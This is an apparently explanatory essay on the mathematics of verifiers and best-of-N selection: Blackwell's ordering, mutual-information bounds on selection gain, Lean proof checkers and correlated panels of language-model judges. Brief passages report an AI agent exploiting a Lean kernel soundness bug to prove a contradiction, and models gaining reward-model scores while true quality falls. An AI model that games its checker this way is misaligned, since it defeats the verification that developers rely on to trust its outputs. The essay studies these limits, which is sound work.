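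A verifier can provide little information and still have a high limit on selection accuracy. Suppose one accepts only 9% of correct candidates and 0.1% of wrong ones. At a base rate of 0.2, it provides 0.038 bits per verdict, about a tenth as much as the balanced verifier. Its KL divergence is 0.46 bits instead of 2.54, and its Bayes error is higher, at 0.18. But an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 90, which gives a limit of 0.96. With 57 or more candidates, it selects more accurately than the balanced verifier.

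### Blackwell's ordering

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every possible use. He treated an experiment as any observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state. A verifier is an experiment in this sense, with the candidate's quality as the unknown state.

By Blackwell's theorem, verifier A is at least as good as verifier B for every decision, whatever the rewards and penalties, exactly when someone who sees only A's scores can simulate B's by adding random noise, which is called garbling. The noise may depend on A's score but not on the candidate.

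One direction is easy to prove, because anyone who has A's score can use it to simulate a score from B and then act as a user of B would, with the same expected result. Blackwell proved the harder converse in 1951 for two states, which covers candidates that are either correct or wrong, and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), Blackwell gave a new proof without that restriction.

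With two states, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. A is at least as good as B if, for every rule based on B's scores, some rule based on A's scores has no more false positives and no fewer true positives. Equivalently, A's ROC curve never lies below B's if rules may choose at random between two thresholds.

For verifiers that only accept or reject, A is at least as good as B under Blackwell's criterion exactly when A's likelihood ratio for acceptance is at least as large as B's and its likelihood ratio for rejection is no larger than B's. This is because A's ROC curve consists of two straight lines whose slopes are these ratios, and B's point must lie on or below both lines for A to be at least as good.

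| Verifier | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | Likelihood ratio of a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | infinite | 0.37 |
| Balanced | 9 | 0.11 |
| Lenient | 4.8 | 0 |

In any pair of the three verifiers, the one with more convincing acceptances has less convincing rejections, so no two are comparable, meaning that neither can be simulated by adding noise to the other's verdicts. To match the balanced verifier's 90% acceptance of correct candidates, a user of the strict verifier would have to turn 73% of its rejections into acceptances at random, and would then accept 73% of wrong candidates, compared with the balanced verifier's 10%. Adding noise to the balanced verifier's verdicts cannot reproduce the strict verifier's acceptances, which are always right.

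Because the ordering is partial, the best verifier can depend on the task. The strict verifier is best for judging single candidates at this base rate and for selecting from large pools, the balanced one for selecting from small pools, and the lenient one for screening. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) studies language models that filter proposed solutions to scientific problems before an expert reads them. Valid solutions are rare there, so the aim is to reject as many invalid ones as possible while losing very few valid ones.

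Suppose a screening process may lose at most 5% of correct candidates. The lenient verifier loses none and sends the expert 366 of every 1,000 candidates. The balanced verifier loses 10%, so it would also have to pass a random half of the candidates it rejects, for a total of 630. The strict verifier would have to pass 881 in total.

When two verifiers are comparable, the better one is at least as good for every pool size. Blackwell proved that the ordering is preserved when independent observations are combined, and a selector can add noise to each candidate's score separately. For example, flipping a quarter of the verdicts from Hou's grader with 10% flip noise produces the grader with 30% flip noise, so the noisier grader can never be the better choice.

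*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects error rates for real verifiers. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At those rates, the rule-based checker is better for every decision. At a base rate of 0.2, the language-model verifier would have an accuracy limit of 0.38.

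The reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones. Its acceptances are stronger evidence than the language-model verifier's, with a likelihood ratio of 30 compared with 2.5, but its rejections are weaker evidence, with a ratio of 0.40 compared with 0.24, so neither verifier dominates the other at these rates. The comparison is rough because the reward model's test used artificially corrupted wrong answers.

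### More information without a better verifier

Adding noise cannot increase mutual information, by the data-processing inequality. So if A is at least as good as B in Blackwell's sense, it provides at least as much information at every base rate. But A can provide at least as much information as B at every base rate without being at least as good in Blackwell's sense.

A verifier could label 60% of candidates correctly and mark the other 40% as unsure, regardless of their quality. It would remove 60% of the uncertainty at every base rate, while the balanced verifier never removes more than 53%. But at a base rate of 0.5, someone using the first verifier to judge single candidates would have to guess on the unsure ones and would be wrong 20% of the time, compared with 10% for the balanced verifier.

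*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three hidden states and a choice between two actions. One action has a payoff of 1 in the second state, the other has a payoff of 1 in the third, and neither has any payoff in the first. One signal provides 0.66 bits about the state and allows an expected payoff of 3/8. Another provides only 0.31 bits but allows an expected payoff of 1/2. The more informative signal is good at detecting the first state, where the choice of action makes no difference.

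The less informative signal in this example is a degraded version of the other. We produce it by merging the first two states, redrawing one of them at random, and then applying the more informative channel. This cannot increase the mutual information, whatever the probabilities of the states. But it adds noise before the observation, while Blackwell's theorem concerns noise added afterwards.

Mutual information also does not rank verifiers by Bayes error. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), a thesis on computer security, cites Smith's result that ranking channels by Bayes error is in general unrelated to ranking them by Shannon entropy. Smith studied how easily an attacker can guess a secret in one try.

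Mutual information and Bayes error together still do not determine selection accuracy. Rauh and colleagues describe two mirror-image channels, each of which transmits one state perfectly and the other with 10% noise. When the channels are used as verifiers, the first accepts 90% of correct candidates and no wrong ones, while the second accepts all correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. At a base rate of 0.5, both provide 0.76 bits of mutual information and have a Bayes error of 0.05, but the accuracy limit is 1.00 for the first and 0.91 for the second.

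### What mutual information still guarantees

If the mutual information is zero, selection cannot beat the base rate p. Every score then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so whichever candidate is submitted is correct with probability p, regardless of the scores. Dorner and colleagues obtain the same result for rejection sampling when verdicts are independent of correctness.

This guarantee applies to information about candidates for the same problem. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a base rate of 0.5, and half are hard, with a base rate of 0.01. A verifier that accepts every answer to an easy problem and rejects every answer to a hard one provides 0.28 bits when we pool all the candidates. It is useless for selection because it gives all answers to the same problem the same verdict.

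When the mutual information is positive, it guarantees a minimum value for the accuracy limit. Suppose that c is the highest probability of correctness that any score can indicate. For a given c, a verifier provides the most information if every score leaves a probability of either 0 or c. This follows from the concavity of entropy, and it gives

I(Q;S) ≤ H(Q) − (p/c) h(c)

where h is the entropy of a yes/no question. At a base rate of 0.2 and 0.358 bits, c must be at least 0.55, which is the lenient verifier's limit. It therefore has the lowest limit of any verifier with that much information, if the selector uses the scores as well as possible. At the same base rate, 0.1 bits guarantees a limit of at least 0.27, and 0.5 bits guarantees 0.74.

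However small a verifier's mutual information is, if it is above zero, it does not by itself limit accuracy to below 1. For example, if 20% of candidates are correct, a verifier that accepts 1% of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones provides less than 0.005 bits, but its accuracy approaches 1 as the pool grows.

For small pools, however, mutual information does cap accuracy. If the candidates are independent, N scores provide N times as much information as one. The divergence bound for pools with k correct candidates then applies, with p in place of k/N and N × I(Q;S) as the information. For the verifier that accepts 1% of correct candidates, this bound caps accuracy at 0.31 with ten candidates, and its actual accuracy is 0.21. With 1,000 candidates, the bound no longer limits accuracy, and the verifier reaches 0.89.

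### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker is nearly a strict verifier. In Lean, a widely used language for formal mathematics, a core program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large mathematical collaboration, explains that users can trust a verified proof as far as they trust the kernel's code. The kernel may reject a proof attempt because of a small, repairable gap, but such rejections only increase the number of attempts needed.

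The false positive rate is not exactly zero, because the kernel can have soundness bugs, which are mistakes that allow a proof of a false statement. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Lean's developers found one such bug with the help of an OpenAI model and fixed it in version 4.32.1. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, which AI testing had uncovered. An OpenAI agent used one of these to produce two separate proofs of a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

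The acceptable false positive rate depends on the base rate of correct proofs. If one attempted proof in a million is correct, and one wrong attempt in a million exploits a bug, about half of the accepted proofs will be wrong. Checking a proof again with an independently written checker reduces this risk, because a wrong proof would have to exploit flaws in both programs to be accepted.

Even a perfect kernel checks only the formal statement, which may not match the intended one. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, separates three questions: whether the statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking software is sound, and whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. A critic had objected that the kernel checked only how the proof was assembled. According to the audit, checking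 how a formal proof is assembled is the same as checking that its argument holds.

Errors in formal statements are common enough to matter. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five sets of problems written in Lean. Some statements omitted a necessary condition, and others left out part of the question. Several changed the meaning of the problem by using subtraction on natural numbers, where Lean rounds negative results up to zero.

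Some formal statements had contradictory assumptions, which make any conclusion provable. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a case from a reference work on mathematical functions. A reviewer translated the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics and judged it faithful, but a later review of the proof found the contradiction. The researchers now test for this by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checking whether the proof still passes, which would show that it never depended on the conclusion.

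A faulty statement affects every candidate for that problem, so drawing more candidates does not reduce the risk. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that automatically translates answers into formal statements before trying to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%.

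## How much can selection raise quality when quality is a matter of degree?

In many tasks, candidates are better or worse rather than simply correct or wrong. For example, one summary may be clearer than another, or one program faster. The hidden quality Q is then a number, and we measure success by the gain, which is the average quality of the submitted candidate minus that of a randomly chosen one. The limit on the gain depends on both the verifier's information and how widely the candidates vary in quality.

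### A bound from statistics

The limit comes from work on a different problem. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2016) studies how misleading a result is likely to be when an analyst picks it after seeing the data. In the paper's example, an analyst measures 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the gene most strongly correlated with weight change. Part of that correlation is luck, so the correlation tends to shrink when someone repeats the study.

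Let φ₁, …, φ_N be the measured results, μ₁, …, μ_N their averages over repeated studies, and T the number of the result the analyst reports. Russo and Zou proved that

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2 I(T;φ))

Here E denotes an average, and I(T;φ) is the mutual information between the choice and the whole list of results. The information is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The number σ describes the spread of each result and must satisfy

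E[e^(λ(φ_i − μ_i))] ≤ e^(λ²σ²/2)

for every λ. This condition, called sub-Gaussian, keeps extreme values rare. For a bell curve, σ is the standard deviation. For values confined to an interval, half the interval's width is always large enough. The results need not be independent of one another.

The proof has four steps.

1. Write I(T;φ) as an average of KL divergences. For each i, take the divergence of the distribution of the whole list when T = i from its ordinary distribution, and weight it by the probability that T = i.
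2. Keep only φ_i from the list in each term. By the data-processing inequality, this cannot increase the divergence.
3. Let Δ_i be the amount by which the average of φ_i rises when T = i. A standard formula for KL divergence, due to Donsker and Varadhan, shows that the divergence is at least λΔ_i − λ²σ²/2 for any λ. Setting λ = Δ_i/σ² gives Δ_i²/(2σ²).
4. Average over i. The average of Δ_T² is at most 2σ² I(T;φ), and the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares.

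If the analyst chooses without looking at the data, the information and the bias are both zero. They are also zero if the choice depends only on features of the data that are unrelated to the results. For example, when a gene's measurements are normally distributed, their sample variance is independent of their sample mean, so picking the gene with the largest sample variance does not bias its mean.

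### From bias to gain

The theorem holds for any random quantities, so φ_i can be the true quality of candidate i and T the verifier's choice. If all the candidates come from the same generator, every μ_i is the same and the left-hand side is the gain. The lucky variation that misleads the analyst is useful here, because the goal is to pick candidates that turned out better than the generator's average.

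The selector computes T from the scores, so by the data-processing inequality T has no more information about quality than the scores do. If the candidates are independent and the verifier scores each one separately, N scores carry N times the information of one. Hence

gain ≤ σ√(2N × I(Q;S))

When quality lies between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2 and the general bound becomes √(I(T;φ)/2). Zhang and colleagues use this form in *Best-of-Evidence*, counting only the information that the checks add to what the selector already knew. In their example, the selector chooses among 16 candidates using four claim checks, each correct 90% of the time. The checks provide 2.12 bits of information, which limits the gain over a blind guess to at most 0.86, and the exact gain is 0.59.

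### Bell-curve quality with bell-curve errors

Suppose that quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the verifier's score is the quality plus an independent bell-curve error. A formula that Russo and Zou give for this case can be written in terms of ρ, the correlation between score and quality:

I(Q;S) = ½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)) bits

A score that carries 0.1 bits has a correlation of 0.36 with quality. The variance of its errors is 6.7 times the variance of quality.

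A candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average has, on average, a quality ρz standard deviations above average. If e_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, the gain from best-of-N is

gain = ρ e_N σ

*Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) gives an equivalent formula. For 16 candidates, e_N is 1.77, so the winning score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, but the winner's quality is only 0.64σ above the mean. The 16 scores carry 1.6 bits (1.11 nats) of information about quality, for which Russo and Zou's bound allows a gain of up to 1.49σ.

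The bound is too high because it counts everything the scores reveal about all 16 candidates, while the selector can use them only to pick one. Applying the theorem to estimates of quality gives a tighter bound. For each candidate, let the estimate be the average quality of candidates with that score. Replacing true quality with these estimates leaves the expected result of any score-based choice unchanged, but the estimates have a standard deviation of only ρσ. A choice among N candidates carries at most ln N nats, so

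gain ≤ ρσ√(2 ln N)

The table gives gains and bounds as multiples of σ. The Russo–Zou column uses N × 0.1 bits or log₂ N bits, whichever is smaller.

| Candidates | Gain, 0.1-bit score | Bound from estimates | Russo–Zou bound | Gain, perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 1.49 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 3.33 | 2.83 |
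| 1,024 | 1.17 | 1.34 | 3.72 | 3.25 |

The gain can grow without limit as candidates are added, whereas accuracy on right-or-wrong answers has a ceiling if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that e_N never exceeds √(2 ln N) and approaches it as N grows. This growth is very slow. Doubling the gain of 0.64σ by drawing more candidates requires about 2,900 of them instead of 16. Doubling it with the same 16 candidates requires a score that carries 0.53 bits per candidate, about five times as much information.

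### When the growth stops

The gain grows without limit only if the scores are fine-grained, the verifier's errors are rarely extreme, and there is no best possible quality. Suppose the verifier reports only whether its 0.1-bit score is above average. The selector then has to choose at random among the accepted candidates. Their average quality is 0.29σ above the generator's average, so the gain can't exceed that, however many candidates there are.

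The gain from best-of-N depends on the shape of the error distribution as well as its spread. Li considers errors with a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks as e^(−x/b) for some scale b, much more slowly than a bell curve's. If quality follows a bell curve, the gain then levels off at σ²/b as N grows. This happens because the highest score in a large pool belongs to a candidate with an unusually large positive error, and drawing more candidates mostly finds larger errors. If these errors have the same variance as those of the 0.1-bit score, the limit is 0.49σ, which is less than the gain from 16 candidates with bell-curve errors.

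When the errors have even heavier tails, adding candidates can lower the quality of the selected answer. If the errors follow a power law and quality follows a bell curve, an extremely high score is almost entirely error, and the gain from selection falls back towards zero as the pool grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds a similar decline for right-or-wrong answers when wrong candidates dominate the highest scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far the selected output can stray from what the generator usually produces, and reports that performance then does not decline as the pool grows.

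Real quality scales often have a maximum, but a bell curve has none. Li tested formulas for a related procedure, in which a language model repeatedly edits a program and keeps the new version if its noisy score is higher. The programs packed items into bins, and the highest possible score was 1. When each comparison used 64 test cases, a formula based on bell-curve quality predicted scores above 1 in every setting.

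### How far one choice can shift the output

A choice among N candidates carries at most log₂ N bits, which caps the gain even with a perfect verifier. For 16 candidates, the limit is 4 bits, so the gain is at most 2.35σ. Russo and Zou also consider picking at random among the best few. Picking from the best 4 of 16 this way carries only 2 bits about quality, which lowers the cap to 1.67σ. If quality follows a bell curve, the best 4 average 1.20σ above the mean.

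Another way to measure the effect of selection is to compare the outputs of best-of-N with those of the generator alone. Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score lower than a given output. For a random output, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of N, u has density N u^(N−1), because all the other N − 1 candidates must score lower. This density is also the likelihood ratio between the two distributions, so the KL divergence of best-of-N from the generator is the average of its logarithm:

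ln N + (N − 1) E[ln u] = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/N for the winner. With 16 candidates, the divergence is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. The choice contains more than this, 4 bits, because it also includes the information that each loser scored below the winner.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper limit on the divergence, though researchers had long treated it as exact. Suppose a generator has two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-N almost always submits the good one when N is large, so its probability roughly doubles and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for 16 candidates and keeps growing with N. It is accurate when repeated outputs are rare. If no output has a probability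 above one in a million, the error for 16 candidates is less than 0.0005 nats.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the limit under broader conditions and turns it into a bound on quality:

gain ≤ σ√(2(ln N − (N − 1)/N))

When quality follows a bell curve, this bound is close to what a perfect verifier achieves. With 16 candidates the bound is 1.92σ and a perfect verifier gains 1.77σ. With 1,024 candidates the figures are 3.44σ and 3.25σ. The bound also holds for true quality when the verifier makes mistakes, because the limit on the divergence is the same whichever score ranks the candidates. However, it does not depend on the verifier's accuracy, so it is far too high for a weak verifier such as the 0.1-bit score.

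Mroueh adds a guarantee for verifiers whose score never differs from true quality by more than a known amount, ε. The average gain in true quality is then within 2ε of the average gain in score, and within 1.56ε for 16 candidates. Real reward models rarely have a known ε. Mroueh cites experiments in which the score kept rising as optimisation became stronger while true quality began to fall, and attributes the fall to reward models overestimating the quality of outputs they score highly.

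Beirami and colleagues measure improvement by the win rate, the probability that the selected output beats a new one from the generator. When the two are compared by the selector's own score, the win rate is at most N/(N + 1), or 94% for 16 candidates. In the bell-curve example, an output selected with the 0.1-bit score wins only about 68% of the time when the two are compared by true quality.

### What a bit is worth

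One objection to these bounds is that bits do not measure value. Suppose a coin toss decides the order of two candidates, one worth V and the other worth nothing. One bit is enough to identify the valuable candidate, which raises the expected value of the choice from V/2 to V, whether V is a dollar or a million dollars.

The bound accounts for V through σ. The values lie between 0 and V, so σ can be V/2, and 1 bit (0.69 nats) allows a gain of up to 0.59V. The actual gain is 0.5V. Information limits the gain only in units of σ, so we can't calculate from the number of bits alone how much money, time or safety a choice can gain.

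An observed bit can add more than one bit of control. Suppose a device accepts a million-bit message only if it comes with a 50-bit password. Someone who has one guess at the password succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and so gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while someone who knows the password gets all million bits through. Knowing those 50 bits therefore adds almost a million bits of control over the device.

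The password also shows why σ is not always the standard deviation. Treat the 2⁵⁰ possible passwords as candidates, one worth V and the rest worth nothing. The standard deviation of a candidate's value is V/2²⁵, or about 0.00000003V. Using that as σ would limit the gain from 50 bits to 0.00000025V, while the true gain is almost V. But the rare large value breaks the sub-Gaussian condition at such a small σ. For a candidate worth V with probability p below 1/2 and nothing otherwise, the smallest σ that satisfies the condition is given by

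σ² = V² (1 − 2p) / (2 ln((1 − p)/p))

With p = 2⁻⁵⁰, σ is 0.12V, four million times the standard deviation. The bound for 50 bits is then V, almost exactly the true gain. The same formula tightens the bound for the 16 candidates in *Best-of-Evidence*. With p = 1/16, σ is 0.40 instead of 0.5, which lowers the bound from 0.86 to 0.69. The exact gain is 0.59.

As in the search for one correct candidate, the value of the bits depends on how they are spread. Knowing 25 bits of the password gives a one in 34 million chance of opening the device. A source that reveals the whole password half the time also provides 25 bits on average, but it raises that chance to one half. The bound allows a gain of 0.71V in both cases.

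Information can also be useless because it concerns the wrong candidate. Russo and Zou describe a rule that looks only at the first result and uses its value to decide which of the others to report. The choice then carries a lot of information about the list, but if the results are independent, it carries none about the one reported, so the bias is zero. A selector using this rule would produce no gain.

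Selection is also limited by coverage, the chance that the candidates include a correct answer. Even with a perfect check, 1,024 random guesses at the password have less than a one in a trillion chance of success.

### When quality has heavy tails

For some distributions, no finite σ satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition, and selection can gain much more. Suppose quality follows an exponential distribution, under which the probability of exceeding x shrinks as e^(−x). A perfect verifier then gains 2.38 standard deviations with 16 candidates and 6.5 with 1,024, compared with 1.77 and 3.25 for a bell curve. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2016), in *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements*, extend the bound to distributions of this kind by adding a term proportional to the information itself:

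gain ≤ σ√(2I) + cI

Here I is I(T;φ) in nats, and the constants σ and c describe the upper tail. Mroueh concludes from a similar bound that, unlike a better selection algorithm, a generator that occasionally produces exceptionally good outputs can raise the ceiling on the gain.

Power laws have still heavier tails. Their extreme values are so common that the average of e^(λφ) is infinite for every positive λ, and the proof of Russo and Zou's bound fails. Suppose we know only that the β-norm of quality is finite, meaning that

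σ_β = (E|φ − μ|^β)^(1/β)

is finite for some β above 1. (For β = 2, this is the standard deviation.) A short argument, which Jiao and colleagues also give, limits the gain. The largest of N deviations, raised to the power β, is at most the sum of all N deviations raised to that power. This sum averages Nσ_β^β, and taking the β-th root gives

gain ≤ N^(1/β) σ_β

With β = 3, selecting from a million candidates could gain up to 100σ₃, while the Russo–Zou limit for a bell curve is 5.3σ. Jiao and colleagues show that the rate N^(1/β) is nearly the best possible by constructing a distribution whose gain falls short of it only by a logarithmic factor. They conclude that mutual information is not the right measure for every distribution, and replace it with measures suited to the distribution's tails.

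*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the gain grows without limit while the information stays bounded. Quality exceeds x with probability e^(−x^θ), where θ is less than 1. The selector submits the best of the N candidates with a probability proportional to 1/ln N, and otherwise submits a random one. The table gives results for θ = 1/2 and a probability of exactly 1/ln N.

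| Candidates | Information in the choice (bits) | Gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 0.85 | 1.8 |
| A million | 1.07 | 3.3 |
| A trillion | 1.22 | 6.4 |

The information never exceeds 1 nat, or 1.44 bits. For bell-curve quality, that much information would limit the gain to 1.41 standard deviations.

The replacement for mutual information uses Rényi divergence of an order above 1, which gives more weight to large likelihood ratios. This matters when a developer trains a model to earn high scores while limiting its KL divergence from the original. If the score is heavy-tailed, a model within that limit can still earn an arbitrarily high average score by making extreme outputs slightly more common. Best-of-N is safer in this respect because its likelihood ratio never exceeds N. For the family of distributions in the example, the average score under best-of-N grows no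 faster than (ln N)^(1/θ).

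## Do repeated checks, more verifiers or agreement among candidates raise the limit?

The limits in the previous sections apply to a verifier that scores each candidate once. A developer can also run the verifier again, add a second verifier or compare the candidates' answers with one another. Any of these can raise the limit on selection if it adds information about correctness that the first score did not contain.

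### What a second check adds

Let S₁ and S₂ be the results of two checks on the same candidate. The chain rule for mutual information is

I(Q;S₁,S₂) = I(Q;S₁) + I(Q;S₂|S₁)

The last term is the information that S₂ provides about Q to someone who already knows S₁. It is never negative, so a second check cannot reduce the total. It is zero if S₂ is a copy of S₁.

Suppose two verifiers like the one in the worked example check every candidate, and their errors are independent given correctness. This means that among correct candidates, a mistake by the first verifier makes a mistake by the second no more likely, and the same holds among wrong candidates. With a base rate of 0.2, the expected counts for 1,000 candidates are:

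| Verdicts | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 162 | 8 | 95% |
| One accepts, one rejects | 36 | 144 | 20% |
| Both reject | 2 | 648 | 0.3% |

The first verdict provides 0.358 bits and the second only 0.168, because the first has already removed half of the uncertainty. The second check still raises the limit on selection accuracy from 0.69 to 0.95 and lowers the Bayes error from 0.10 to 0.046. If one check accepts a candidate and the other rejects it, the verdicts cancel out and the candidate's probability of being correct returns to the base rate.

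*Odds Law* uses the data-processing inequality to show that no combination of checks that all rely on the same evidence can be more reliable than the best decision based directly on that evidence.

### Verifiers with independent errors

If verifiers' errors are independent given whether a candidate is correct, the probability that they all accept it is the product of their separate acceptance probabilities. Their likelihood ratios also multiply, so the logarithms of those ratios add. *Odds Law* gives an example in which 55% of candidates are correct and each verifier accepts 80% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by 4.

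| Acceptances | Probability correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 0.987 |
| 4 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.9992 |

Requiring five acceptances also rejects many correct candidates, since only 33% of them pass all five checks. The generator has to produce about 5.5 candidates for each one that passes. If checking stops at the first rejection, this takes about 13 checks. For comparison, the paper estimates that a majority vote among samples that are each right 55% of the time would need about 1,400 samples to be equally reliable. (That estimate uses a cautious bound. A bell-curve approximation gives about 950.)

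When verifiers differ in accuracy, the best rule adds the log likelihood ratios of their verdicts, which amounts to a weighted vote. Even a weaker verifier can help. If we add a verifier with a likelihood ratio of 4 to the one in the worked example, which has a ratio of 9, acceptance by both multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 36. At a base rate of 0.2, the limit on selection accuracy rises from 0.69 to 0.90.

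*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if models make independent errors, the k most accurate models are the best set of that size, both for minimising error and for maximising mutual information. This can change when models share errors, because a less accurate verifier that makes different mistakes can add much more than a second copy of the best verifier, which adds nothing if it makes exactly the same mistakes.

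Independence also makes verifiers much easier to combine. Twenty yes/no verifiers can produce more than a million patterns of verdicts, and a developer would otherwise need the probability of each pattern for correct candidates and again for wrong ones. If the verifiers are independent, 40 error rates are enough, two for each verifier. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* assumes independence in Weaver, its method for combining weak verifiers. However, *FUSE* (2026), which combines verifiers without labelled answers, reports that the verifiers in Weaver's data remain correlated even after accounting for whether the answer is correct.

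### The effective number of votes

Suppose n judges vote on a candidate. Let each vote be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, with variance σ², and let γ be the correlation between any two votes. The variance of the share of right votes combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

variance = (nσ² + n(n − 1)γσ²)/n² = (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)γ)

With independent votes, the variance would be σ²/n. The correlated votes therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

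effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

If every pair of judges has the same positive correlation γ, n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/γ. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand judges are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones. The statistician Leslie Kish used the formula for surveys, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers.

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but it does not determine how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* proves that as the panel grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. Consider two panels whose judges are right 92% of the time on average, with a correlation of 0.35:

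- On the first panel, each judge is always right about 80% of candidates and has a 60% chance of being right about the rest. With enough judges, the majority is almost always right.
- On the second panel, each judge has a 96% chance of being right about most candidates but only a 22% chance on a deceptive 5%. The majority's accuracy approaches 95%, because adding judges only makes it more certain to be wrong about the deceptive candidates.

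Both panels have an effective number of less than 3, however large they are.

### Panels of language-model judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families as judges on three sets of language-inference problems. On two of the sets, the judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the first set, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other two sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

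Kohli also simulated independent judges with the same error rates as the real ones, allowing some problems to be harder than others. On the first set, the simulated judges' majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Unanimous verdicts from the real panel were right 91% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% expected from independent judges. Standard methods for weighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even when those methods used the correct answers.

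Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous problems. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many problems on which they disagreed, so a judge could be marked wrong for a reading that many people shared. But the effective number was also 2.0 on RewardBench, a different kind of task in which judges choose the better of two responses.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also used RewardBench, along with a set of responses compared for safety. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. On RewardBench, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the effective number of judges was 3.5. GPT, Claude and Grok judges were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The table compares four panels in which each model serves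 as one judge.

| Panel | Judges | Effective number, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, safety set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | 5 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The most accurate panel on RewardBench had the smallest effective number. On the safety set, where the strongest models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best. Stronger and weaker models shared few errors, with an average correlation of 0.07 on RewardBench. Using models from different companies helped much less, because the strongest models' errors were about as correlated across companies as within one.

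Shared errors also make comparisons between AI systems look more certain than they are. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of responses give 1,000 votes, but the votes are not independent. On one category of RewardBench, a test that treated the votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of repeated samples, while a test that treated each pair as one observation found one in only 52%.

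### When repeated checks lower precision

A language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, so a developer might ask it several times and follow the majority. Iyengar derives the condition under which this lowers the limit on selection accuracy. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false positive rates of a single verdict, and let T_k and F_k be the rates for a majority of k verdicts. By the odds rule, the limit depends on the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A majority of k verdicts therefore lowers it exactly when

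F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁

Repeated checks do harm if they increase acceptances of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptances of correct ones, not merely if they increase false acceptances.

In Iyengar's example, the judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and always rejects the other 10%. Among wrong answers, 60% each have a 75% chance of being accepted, and the other 40% each have a 5% chance. A single verdict therefore has a false positive rate of 0.47. With many verdicts, a majority vote accepts all of the first group of wrong answers, so the false positive rate rises to 0.60 while the true positive rate stays at 0.9. At a base rate of 0.4, the limit falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

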